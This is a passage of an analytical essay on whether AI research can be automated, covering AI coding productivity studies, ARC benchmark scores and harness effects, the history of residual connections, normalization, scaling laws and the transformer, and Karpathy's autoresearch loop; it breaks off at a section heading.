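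Adoption raised output by about 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One plausible reason is that old code reflects many decisions that nobody wrote down. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

Writing more code also moved the bottleneck to review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the average load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would not reveal code that works but is hard to maintain.

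Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the same bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, recorded 180 percent more code changes but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise.

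Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that σ, which measures how readily one kind of work can replace another, is 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At that value, the bottleneck formula that Autor presents gives a gain of about 2.2 times from automating nine-tenths of the work, compared with the earlier tenfold gain. Their estimate is for stages of software production, and the value for research may differ.

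Even when people are the bottleneck, the work left to them may not need fluid intelligence. For example, a reviewer may be going through a familiar list of checks that her employer does not yet trust an agent to perform.

### Why agents fail

Only failures on novel problems support the view that ordinary work needs fluid intelligence. An agent can also fail because nobody gave it the relevant facts, because it forgot what it learned last month, or because it made a mistake on a task it usually does well.

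The clearest evidence is for slips, which are errors in work the model is already able to do. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 often lost comparisons because of bad formatting, so they gave it a general instruction to check its work, including by looking at its finished pages as images. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15 to 97 percent. Black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files disappeared, and its success rate rose by 5 percentage points. The instruction could not have given GPT-5 the ability to solve new kinds of problems, so it must already have been able to do this part of the work. The second agent that criticizes drafts on the Remote Labor Index helps for much the same reason.

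Patwardhan and colleagues also gave models versions of the tasks with less context, and the models did worse. A new employee would struggle too, but could ask someone for the missing information. Memory is harder to assess because each task in these tests stands alone, so nothing depends on what a client said months earlier. Patel's explanation, that models fall behind because they do not improve with practice, therefore remains largely untested. None of these causes explains the failures at transcribing music, but those failures aren't evidence that models struggle with novel problems either, since musicians learn transcription as a skill.

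Chollet expected an employer to notice on the first day if a model were doing a programmer's job. Sumner's agents caused trouble within two minutes, but the problem was one familiar to any team that shares a folder of files. However, test designers choose tasks with clear instructions and results that judges can compare, which excludes many situations where nobody knows what to do.

### The number of software engineers

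Chollet also predicted in June 2024 that there would be more software engineers by June 2029. The employment data so far are mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI 19 percent below that of their peers. That gap is large, but it covers more than software, and total employment of engineers can grow while firms hire fewer beginners.

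At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of people contributing code in a given month grew by about half, even though the firm labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI by the end of the period. The growth in contributors is inferred from pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold in total and 2.09-fold per active developer. Some of the contributors were probably managers who had written little code before, and one expanding firm is weak evidence about an industry.

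## The ARC puzzles as a test of fluid intelligence

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) so that every problem in it would be unfamiliar to the test-taker. Office work, by contrast, mixes familiar and unfamiliar problems, and an outsider can seldom tell afterwards which were which. Chollet published ARC in 2019 with a formal definition of intelligence, which explains much of the test's design.

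### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that experimenters can raise a system's score on one task as high as they like, by building in enough knowledge or training it on enough data, without making it any better at learning the next task. For example, a chess program's skill, unlike a human player's, may come from its programmers' thinking.

He therefore put his definition of intelligence, efficiency at acquiring skill, into a formula. Without the weights he adds for the value of each task and for different courses of training, it is:

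intelligence = average over tasks of [skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system already knows about the task when it starts, and experience is the information it receives about the task while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the situations it has to handle differ from those it practised on. Scope is the set of tasks averaged over. If two systems reach the same skill at the same difficulty, but one needs four times as much prior knowledge and experience, that one is a quarter as intelligent by this measure. Chollet defines these quantities using the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job. No general method can compute that length, so in practice the formula guides test design but does not produce scores.

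*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about the definition of intelligence. One speaker doubts that everything people call intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Accepting this is enough to justify ARC as a measure of fluid intelligence, which is how Chollet offered it.

### A sample puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle of the kind ARC contains. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

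```
Example 1                Example 2                Test
2 2 0 0     0 0 0 0      0 2 2 0     0 2 2 0      0 0 4 0
0 0 0 3  →  0 0 0 3      2 2 0 0  →  2 2 0 0      5 0 4 4  →  ?
0 0 3 3     0 0 3 3      0 0 0 3     0 0 0 0      5 0 0 4
```

Erasing everything except the largest shape fits both examples, so the solver should erase the 5s. The first example alone would also fit erasing colour 2 or erasing whatever is in the top left corner, but in the second example colour 2 survives and a cell vanishes from the bottom right. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and usually two to six examples, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026).

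The solver needs only the ability to count and the idea that touching cells form an object, not vocabulary or facts. Chollet calls this core knowledge and believes that any four- or five-year-old has it. If everyone has the same priors and sees the same few examples, the denominator of his formula is the same for everyone, and a better score means more efficient learning. But a developer can still train a system on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand, which gives it larger priors that can't be detected from its score.

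Patel suggested in the 2024 interview that models might simply have trouble seeing a picture in a string of digits. Chollet replied that models fine-tuned on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them, so they could evidently read the format. He thought they failed on new puzzles because each one needed a new rule.

### Scores on the first two versions

At the time of the interview, Jack Cole had reached about 35 percent on the ARC puzzles with a small language model of 240 million parameters. Chollet told Patel that Cole trained it on millions of generated puzzles and then, for every test puzzle, trained a copy a little further on that puzzle's own examples. Without this last step, which itself depended on the earlier training, the model scored 1 or 2 percent. Chollet estimated that average people score about 85 percent, based on a sample of online workers that Patel thought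 might not be typical.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the ARC puzzles, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. Chollet had thought it unlikely that a language model would reach 80 percent within a year. One did so in six months, although OpenAI had trained o3 on many of ARC's public practice puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and an annual contest, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People with no training can solve all of its puzzles, but the best model scored only 3.0 percent in May 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's own table listed GPT-6 Astra at 95.0 percent. The contest is stricter, because entries run offline on puzzles that no company has seen. Chollet and colleagues report a winning score of 24 percent in 2025, at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026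 with 91.25 percent, and three other teams also passed 85 percent. Running offline rules out leaked answers, but the entries could still have been trained on similar puzzles.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces still pictures with 135 small turn-based games, each with several levels. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. She has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to do it.

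The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1, (h / a)²).

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and using fewer actions than the person earns no extra credit. Counting actions measures experience directly, so this version comes closer to Chollet's formula than the earlier ones did, though thinking between actions doesn't lower the score.

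The statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games does not mean that the average person would score 100 percent. At launch, the human baseline h came from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent, the score for using 44 percent more actions than the baseline on every level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the baseline as the median player who finished the level, which is easier to match. A change of baseline could raise scores somewhat, but by much less than they rose in 2026.

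| Model | Result from | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

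People explain this rise in three ways. The models may have acquired some fluid intelligence, their developers may have trained them on enough similar puzzles to cover the test, or the harness may have produced part of the gain. These explanations are compatible, and each accounts for some of the figures.

### The harness

The effect of the harness is the easiest to measure, because ARC Prize ran the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only the notes it writes, and drops the oldest messages once the record gets too long. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning and summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Bigio and Sanders found that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

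Poor play in the standard harness can therefore look like poor reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation identified three systematic kinds of error in 160 runs by two earlier models. Bigio and Sanders examined runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of its confusion to having to work out the game again on every turn. Remembering earlier moves seems to have mattered more than thinking hard about the next one. Even with its reasoning setting at "none," GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

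Neither change told the model anything about the games. A harness that does can produce high but meaningless scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent with a handwritten harness on a game the harness's writers knew, and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This seems right, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

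The harness cannot explain the differences between models, though, because the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.37 percent to 81.2 percent in about nine months.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Cognizant, a technology company, trained a model of 75 million parameters from scratch on nothing but ARC data. It solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC, close to o3's lower score, and took a little over four hours on a single chip. The model isn't useful for other work, so a system built for the first ARC can score high with very little general ability. On ARC-AGI-2, the same model solved about 17 percent.

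The large models also appear to have been trained on ARC material. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, mentions models that correctly used ARC's code, which represents colours as digits, without being given it. Their training data had clearly included the format, but this does not show that they had memorized any solutions.

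Practice can't be the whole explanation, because some programs solve puzzles without it. CompressARC, which had no training before it saw each puzzle, solved roughly 20 to 34 percent of the first version and 4 percent of the second. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for short rules without a neural network. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. These programs work out rules for each new puzzle, as Chollet wanted, but in a very small domain whose basic concepts their designers had chosen in advance.

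A new format is a better check because developers cannot have prepared for it. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although his test cannot show what Anthropic used. Opus 5 was also developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. One person's benchmark is limited evidence, but it is the most direct available on this point, and it suggests that part of the jump to 30 percent was specific to the ARC-AGI-3 format.

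### Efficiency and cost

The best evidence for fluid intelligence is how few actions GPT-6 Astra needed. In the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. Astra also invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms, and used it to keep track of what it had learned.

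Practice on other games could have taught Astra how to explore, for instance by trying each button once and noting what changes. But Astra still had to infer what the buttons did in a game it had never seen, and it did so from less experience than most people need. In Chollet's terms, its experience was small, but its priors are unknown and may be enormous.

Cost per task is meant to reveal systems that succeed by brute force. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. At most 110 of the 135 games are unpublished, so the run cost at least $171 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. Astra's runs in the standard harness cost more and scored lower, so OpenAI did not get the better result simply by spending more on computing during the test. However, cost per task excludes training, which would include any spending on practice.

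On balance, models can now work out unfamiliar rules within a session, at least in small artificial worlds. This goes beyond fetching a stored template, which is how Chollet described what models did in 2024. It is much less certain how well the ability carries over to formats the models' developers have never seen.

### What Chollet and ARC Prize now say

In 2024, Chollet said he would change his mind if there were many cases of language models adapting to real novelty, and ARC Prize's description of Astra comes close to reporting such cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments and in how efficiently a model learns to do so. In its own post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize describes meaningful progress towards generalization but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

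Chollet has revised his view of what these systems can do. ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models, but maintained that general intelligence still needs new ideas. Chollet has not said in these statements whether his 2024 condition has been met, and he could argue that systems trained to reason are no longer the language models he was criticizing. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra now meets the efficiency standard in one kind of game, but whether it can acquire any skill a human can remains open.

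ARC Prize had said in March that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove general intelligence, so it did not downplay the test after the fact. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones.

### What a score predicts about research

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not make a model a good researcher. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that lead on ARC-AGI-3. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the institute's standard for an employee.

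A low score also predicts little, because a model can play unfamiliar games poorly and still contribute to research in a field like mathematics. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics when it scored 7.8 percent on the games. The limited memory of its harness explains some of this contrast, but training probably explains more, since developers have large amounts of mathematics to train on and can check many of the answers automatically.

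ARC also leaves out much of what makes research difficult. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single observation can be enough to establish a rule. The researcher with six training runs, by contrast, got different results from two runs of the same schedule. Every game also has a goal set by its designers, and the player moves up a level on reaching it. The researcher did not know whether her problem had a solution or was worth spending the day on.

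The ARC results therefore remove one objection to claim B, namely that agents must get stuck whenever AI research departs from a known template. They provide no evidence that agents can choose a problem or judge a noisy result. A more useful measure for claim C, that automating this research would lead to general intelligence, would be the number of actions successive models need in games whose format their developers have never seen.

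## How the main advances in AI were found

The usual argument for claim B, that AI research is mostly routine, is based on the field's history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made it in June 2024 in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He called an AI researcher's job "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things": read the literature, come up with a question, run an experiment, interpret the result and repeat. He thought that even some of the biggest breakthroughs of the previous decade had been simple, such as adding "some normalization," replacing f(x) with f(x) + x, and fixing "an implementation bug" in a rule for how large to make a model.

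Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. His two exceptions are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its parts on any given input. Clark doubts that models can invent radical new ideas yet, but he thinks they could advance the field more slowly without such ideas.

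Aschenbrenner claims that the breakthroughs were easy, while Clark claims that breakthroughs are rare and that the field makes most of its progress without them. Aschenbrenner is wrong if the ideas were simple but hard to find, and Clark is wrong if the rare ideas produced most of the progress.

### Residual connections

Replacing f(x) with f(x) + x solved a problem with deeper neural networks. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and for some years adding layers had improved image recognition, but beyond a certain depth it made the results worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one made more errors even on its training images. This ruled out the usual reason a larger network does worse, which is that it has memorized its training images.

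The four researchers, then at Microsoft, noticed that this result should not happen. One can build a 34-layer network that is exactly as good as the 18-layer one by copying the 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input along unchanged. A good deep network therefore exists, and the training procedure fails to find it. Their remedy was to make "pass the input along" the default for each small block of layers:

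y = F(x) + x.

Here x is the block's input, y is its output, and F is the function its layers compute. If the block works best by passing x through unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. In an ordinary network, the layers would have to learn to reproduce x, which is apparently much harder.

| Error on ImageNet photographs | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
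| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

Using connections that skip layers, Kaiming He and colleagues trained networks of 152 layers and won the main image-recognition contest of 2015. Some early networks already had a direct link from input to output that skipped the layers between. At about the same time as He's team, another group developed "highway networks," whose skipping connections had gates that the network learned to open and close. He's team left out the gates. The two groups arrived at very similar designs, which is good evidence that skipping layers was a natural thing to try in 2015. It was less clear that the version without gates would work better, since a gated network can do everything an ungated one can if it learns to keep its gates open.

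The table also shows how easily a researcher could have missed the idea. In the 18-layer network, residual connections lowered the error by only 0.06 percentage points, which is small enough to be luck. A researcher who was hill climbing (making small changes and keeping those that improve a score) might have tried residual connections on a small network and discarded them.

### Normalization

The second advance was harder to achieve than "just add some normalization" suggests. Researchers had known since at least 1998 that a network trains faster if they rescale its inputs to have an average of zero and a standard spread. Because each layer's output is the next layer's input, several groups had tried rescaling inside the network too. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, report that in their first experiments the model's parameters grew out of control.

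They worked out why with a little algebra. The training procedure treated the average as a fixed number, but the average depended on the layer's bias, a constant that the procedure adjusts. Suppose a layer produces the values 1, 3 and 5 for three images. Subtracting their average gives −2, 0 and 2. If the procedure adds 10 to the bias to raise the values, they become 11, 13 and 15, and subtracting their average gives −2, 0 and 2 again. The network's output has not changed, so the procedure keeps raising the bias indefinitely.

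The solution was to make the normalization part of the network, so that the calculation of each training step takes it into account. Doing this properly over the whole training set would have been too expensive. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore normalized each feature separately and took the averages from the small batch of examples the network was processing anyway. They also gave each feature a learned scale γ and shift β, so that the network could undo the normalization where it did harm:

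y = γ · (x − batch average) / √(batch variance) + β.

An image classifier with this change reached its old accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. The aim was an obvious next step, and carrying it out relied on the chain rule of calculus, which every machine-learning student learns. Diagnosing the failure took some thought, but it seems to be the kind a competent person with the right textbook can manage.

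Later work on normalization looks even more like recombining existing parts. *Batch Normalization* needs a batch, because a single example is its own average and every normalized value would be zero. Within about a year, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) had proposed a variant that avoids this problem. Ioffe and Szegedy, who invented batch normalization, had considered normalizing each example with its own statistics but decided against it because it discards the absolute scale of the values. Today's language models use a version of the method Ioffe and Szegedy rejected, so even the inventors could not tell from first principles which variant would last.

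The two inventions are also connected. According to Kaiming He and colleagues, normalization helped make it possible to train networks with tens of layers, and only then could researchers see that the deeper ones did worse. In almost exactly the loop that Clark describes, researchers made the networks deeper, training failed, they fixed it, and then they made the networks deeper still and found the next failure.

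### The corrected scaling law

The third of Aschenbrenner's examples concerns how to spend a training budget. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). With a fixed C, a developer can have a larger model or more text, but not both. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for the best balance, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it with what is now called the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained. Under the corrected law, a developer with 100 times the computing power should use ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The earlier rule called for more parameters than that and less text.

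*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the problems that later researchers found with the first rule. Its experiments used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and gave every run the same warm-up period (the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises). These were choices about how to run and analyse an experiment, so "an implementation bug" describes them only loosely. The two rules perform about equally well within the range of model sizes that Kaplan's team tested, and their performance differs only at larger scales. Repeating the original experiments at their original size would therefore have shown little benefit from switching rules.

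Of the four advances, this one is closest to routine work. Measuring a published relationship again, more carefully and over a wider range, is a standard procedure in science. But someone still had to suspect that the accepted rule was wrong and have the computing power to check it, and the rule stood for about two years before it was corrected.

### The transformer

Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Researchers had already improved recurrent translation systems by adding attention, which lets the system look back at particular words instead of relying on the summary. In 2017, a team at Google built the transformer, which uses attention without recurrence and can therefore process all the words of a training text at once. Attention by itself ignores word order, so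 the team also gave the model information about each word's position.

The Google team removed the part around which everyone had built the rest of the system. Researchers often remove a part to see whether a system needs it, so this experiment could also be called routine, but the part they remove is usually a minor one. Clark counts the transformer among the rare exceptions to his Lego pattern. Aschenbrenner leaves it off his list of simple breakthroughs, but mentions that the original model trained on just eight GPUs (the chips used to train AI) for a few days. That figure excludes any computing the team used on designs that didn't work, which papers seldom report.

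### How concentrated the gains were

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each innovation contributed. They started from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000. They then trained small transformers, each with one modern component replaced by an older one, and measured how much more computation each model needed. Most of the modern components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Combined, the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM at this small scale, though multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

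Most of the missing efficiency appeared when they made the models larger. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer, and at a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extending these curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to the transformer. The corrected scaling law adds a factor of 3.7 and everything else they counted about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

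log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.72.

On this account, the transformer produced 72 percent of the gain, and the transformer and the scaling law together produced 88 percent. Mixture-of-experts, Clark's other example of a paradigm-shifting idea, contributed about a factor of two, according to published estimates the researchers used.

These percentages are much less certain than they look. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which examined an earlier version of the study, points out that the study's conclusions about large models extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude of computing power. The two innovations kept most of the credit when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling by 25 percent in either direction. But they acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale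 LSTMs well, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

A transformer contains residual connections and normalization layers, and the study's single-layer LSTM had no residual connections, so the 72 percent credited to the transformer includes any benefit from having these parts at all. The largest single advance in the study was therefore partly a combination of smaller ones, and it doesn't fit a sharp division between great ideas and small, combinable parts.

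Better data may also explain much of the progress in AI. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better recipes had made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Their comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the gain from the transformer itself. Much of the improvement in data came from better filtering of web pages, for instance by training a small program to predict which pages will make a model better. Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of Chollet's view mentioned earlier, told them that automated researchers could do much of this by trying different data and measuring the result. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less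 for large models, and that the main value of better recipes may have been to make very large training runs possible.

Together, the studies suggest that small changes to model design have added up to less than their number would imply. Most of the gain came from one large idea (the transformer), better data, and scaling. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument more than Clark's. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a gain of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and several times that by 2023, with much of the increase coming from larger budgets. The field made those gains through Clark's loop of scaling and repairing, but the loop needed a design worth scaling, since five more years of scaling LSTMs would have achieved much less.

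This evidence is consistent with claim B, which is about how researchers spend their time, not which hours matter most. It is harder to reconcile with claim C, that automating AI research would lead to general intelligence. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects something similar. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. Three of the four advances above date from his first age. If he is right, the period Clark described is now ending. Sutskever has an incentive to hold this view, because he runs a company founded on a different approach from that of the large laboratories.

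### Whether the ordinary steps are routine

Some critics argue that even the ordinary steps of research are not routine. Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, Trent Kannegieter responded with *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) in the legal and security publication Lawfare. He argued that reading papers, forming ideas and analysing results all require "contextualization, common sense, and abstract reasoning," because research keeps producing situations that nobody has catalogued. He believed that language models could not reason in such situations, citing their failures at five-digit arithmetic and a best score of 43 percent on the ARC puzzles.

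Later ARC scores undercut his evidence, but his premise is still reasonable. For example, when a 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one on the images it was trained on, the researchers had no established procedure to follow.

The best reply is to accept the premise and ask how much reasoning the situation required. Kaiming He and colleagues had to notice that a deep network can imitate a shallow one, and conclude that the training procedure was therefore at fault. This argument is good but short, and it used only facts that everyone in the field knew. They did not need to fully explain why deep networks are hard to train, and left that question for later work. If most surprises in AI research require about this much reasoning, an agent needs to apply a moderate amount of fluid intelligence often, but far less than a new theory of physics would take. The ARC games have fixed rules,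 so they cannot show whether agents can reason this way from noisy experiments.

Kannegieter also raised the problem of tacit knowledge, which a model cannot learn from text. Aschenbrenner unintentionally gives an example. An intern at a leading laboratory told him that a senior researcher kept declining the intern's proposed experiments because the results were already predictable. Nobody had published those predictions, but the senior researcher had learned to make them by running experiments, and a laboratory can record every experiment it runs. Aschenbrenner expects developers to train models on millions of such results, which would turn some of this tacit knowledge into training data.

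### Simple to state, expensive to find

Short ideas look obvious in hindsight. The expression f(x) + x is only two characters longer than f(x), but so are f(x) − x, f(x) · x and f(x) / x, and a researcher cannot tell from their length which one will let her train a 152-layer network. Aschenbrenner's examples show that a breakthrough can be easy to write down, but he would also have to count the equally short ideas that failed before concluding that breakthroughs are easy to find.

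An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher can think of 10,000 one-line edits to a training program, and exactly one is a breakthrough. Suppose also that each edit takes 100 GPU-hours to test (one GPU running for 100 hours, or 100 GPUs for one hour).

| Search | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Test every edit | 10,000 × 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Test a shortlist of 50 | 50 × 100 | 5,000 |
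| Test every edit briefly, then the best 100 in full | 10,000 × 1 + 100 × 100 | 20,000 |

Testing every edit on a cluster of 1,000 GPUs takes about six weeks, while testing the shortlist of 50 takes five hours. The shortlist is useful only if it includes the breakthrough, and 50 edits chosen at random would include it one time in 200. But the researcher's judgment does not have to be very good. If each new shortlist has a one-in-ten chance of including the right edit, she will need ten shortlists on average. Testing them would take 50,000 GPU-hours, a twentieth of the compute needed to test every edit.

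Before agents, the full search would have required too much labour. If each edit took four hours to write, check and interpret, 10,000 edits would take one person about 20 years. Agents could do this work cheaply and in parallel, making possible searches that no team would have started. They also reduce wasted computing power. Aschenbrenner reports that colleagues at AI laboratories thought they could save between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the computing power on most projects by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. But using more agents does not reduce the million GPU-hours needed for the useful tests.

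Brief tests, as in the last row of the table, are the obvious way to save compute. Aschenbrenner notes that in most AI research, people already run small experiments first and extrapolate to larger ones. This works only if the good edit is among the best 100 in a brief test, and the history above gives reasons to doubt that it would be. Residual connections did almost nothing in the 18-layer network, and the corrected scaling law made little difference at the sizes that Kaplan's team had tested. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some valuable ideas might even reduce performance at small scale. In the other direction, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. The transformer is a more encouraging case, because a modern version already beats the LSTM by a factor of about eight in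 very small experiments.

Aschenbrenner agrees that computing power is probably the most important bottleneck. The best counterargument he has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to frontier progress if more research effort is so valuable, and answered that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that many of these academics work on other problems, that they lack the large laboratories' unpublished knowledge, and that Google DeepMind had not pulled ahead of OpenAI despite rumours that it had far more computing power for experiments. The first two points are plausible and make the comparison hard to interpret, but the third rests on a rumour.

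Aschenbrenner still expects automated researchers to use computing power at least ten times more effectively than people do, and to speed up algorithmic progress by about the same factor. He asks the reader to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, one of the main researchers behind OpenAI's early GPT models. Choosing Radford makes little sense if the job is straightforward, because it would then matter much less who did it. In the example above, using computing power ten times more effectively could mean discarding nine out of ten edits before testing them, while keeping the one that works. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore depends on agents having good judgment about experiments, and the simplicity of past breakthroughs is not evidence that they will have it.

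## Karpathy's autoresearch and other automated experiment loops

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch. It has an agent edit a training program, test each edit briefly and keep the ones that help. This is much the same search as the one for a breakthrough among 10,000 one-line edits. Autoresearch is a convenient test of claim B, that AI research is mostly routine, because the method is very simple and needs no person once it is running.

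### One file, five minutes and one number

Autoresearch has three main files. The first prepares the training text and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second is the training program, about 630 lines that define the model, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters) and the training procedure. The agent may change anything in this file. The third contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes. Data Science Dojo describes the loop that follows:

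1. The agent reads the instructions and the whole training program.
2. It chooses a change and edits the program.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It reads the score and the peak memory use from a log.
5. If the score has improved, the edit stays and becomes the starting point for the next one. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version. Then it returns to step 2.

The score, validation bits per byte, measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training:

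bits per byte = −(1 / B) · Σ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it, and B is the length of the text in bytes (an English letter is one byte). A token given a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and a token given 1/8 adds three, so lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

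This is almost pure hill climbing. The agent doesn't have to explain why an edit worked, because it can decide whether to keep the edit by comparing two numbers.

### The two-day run

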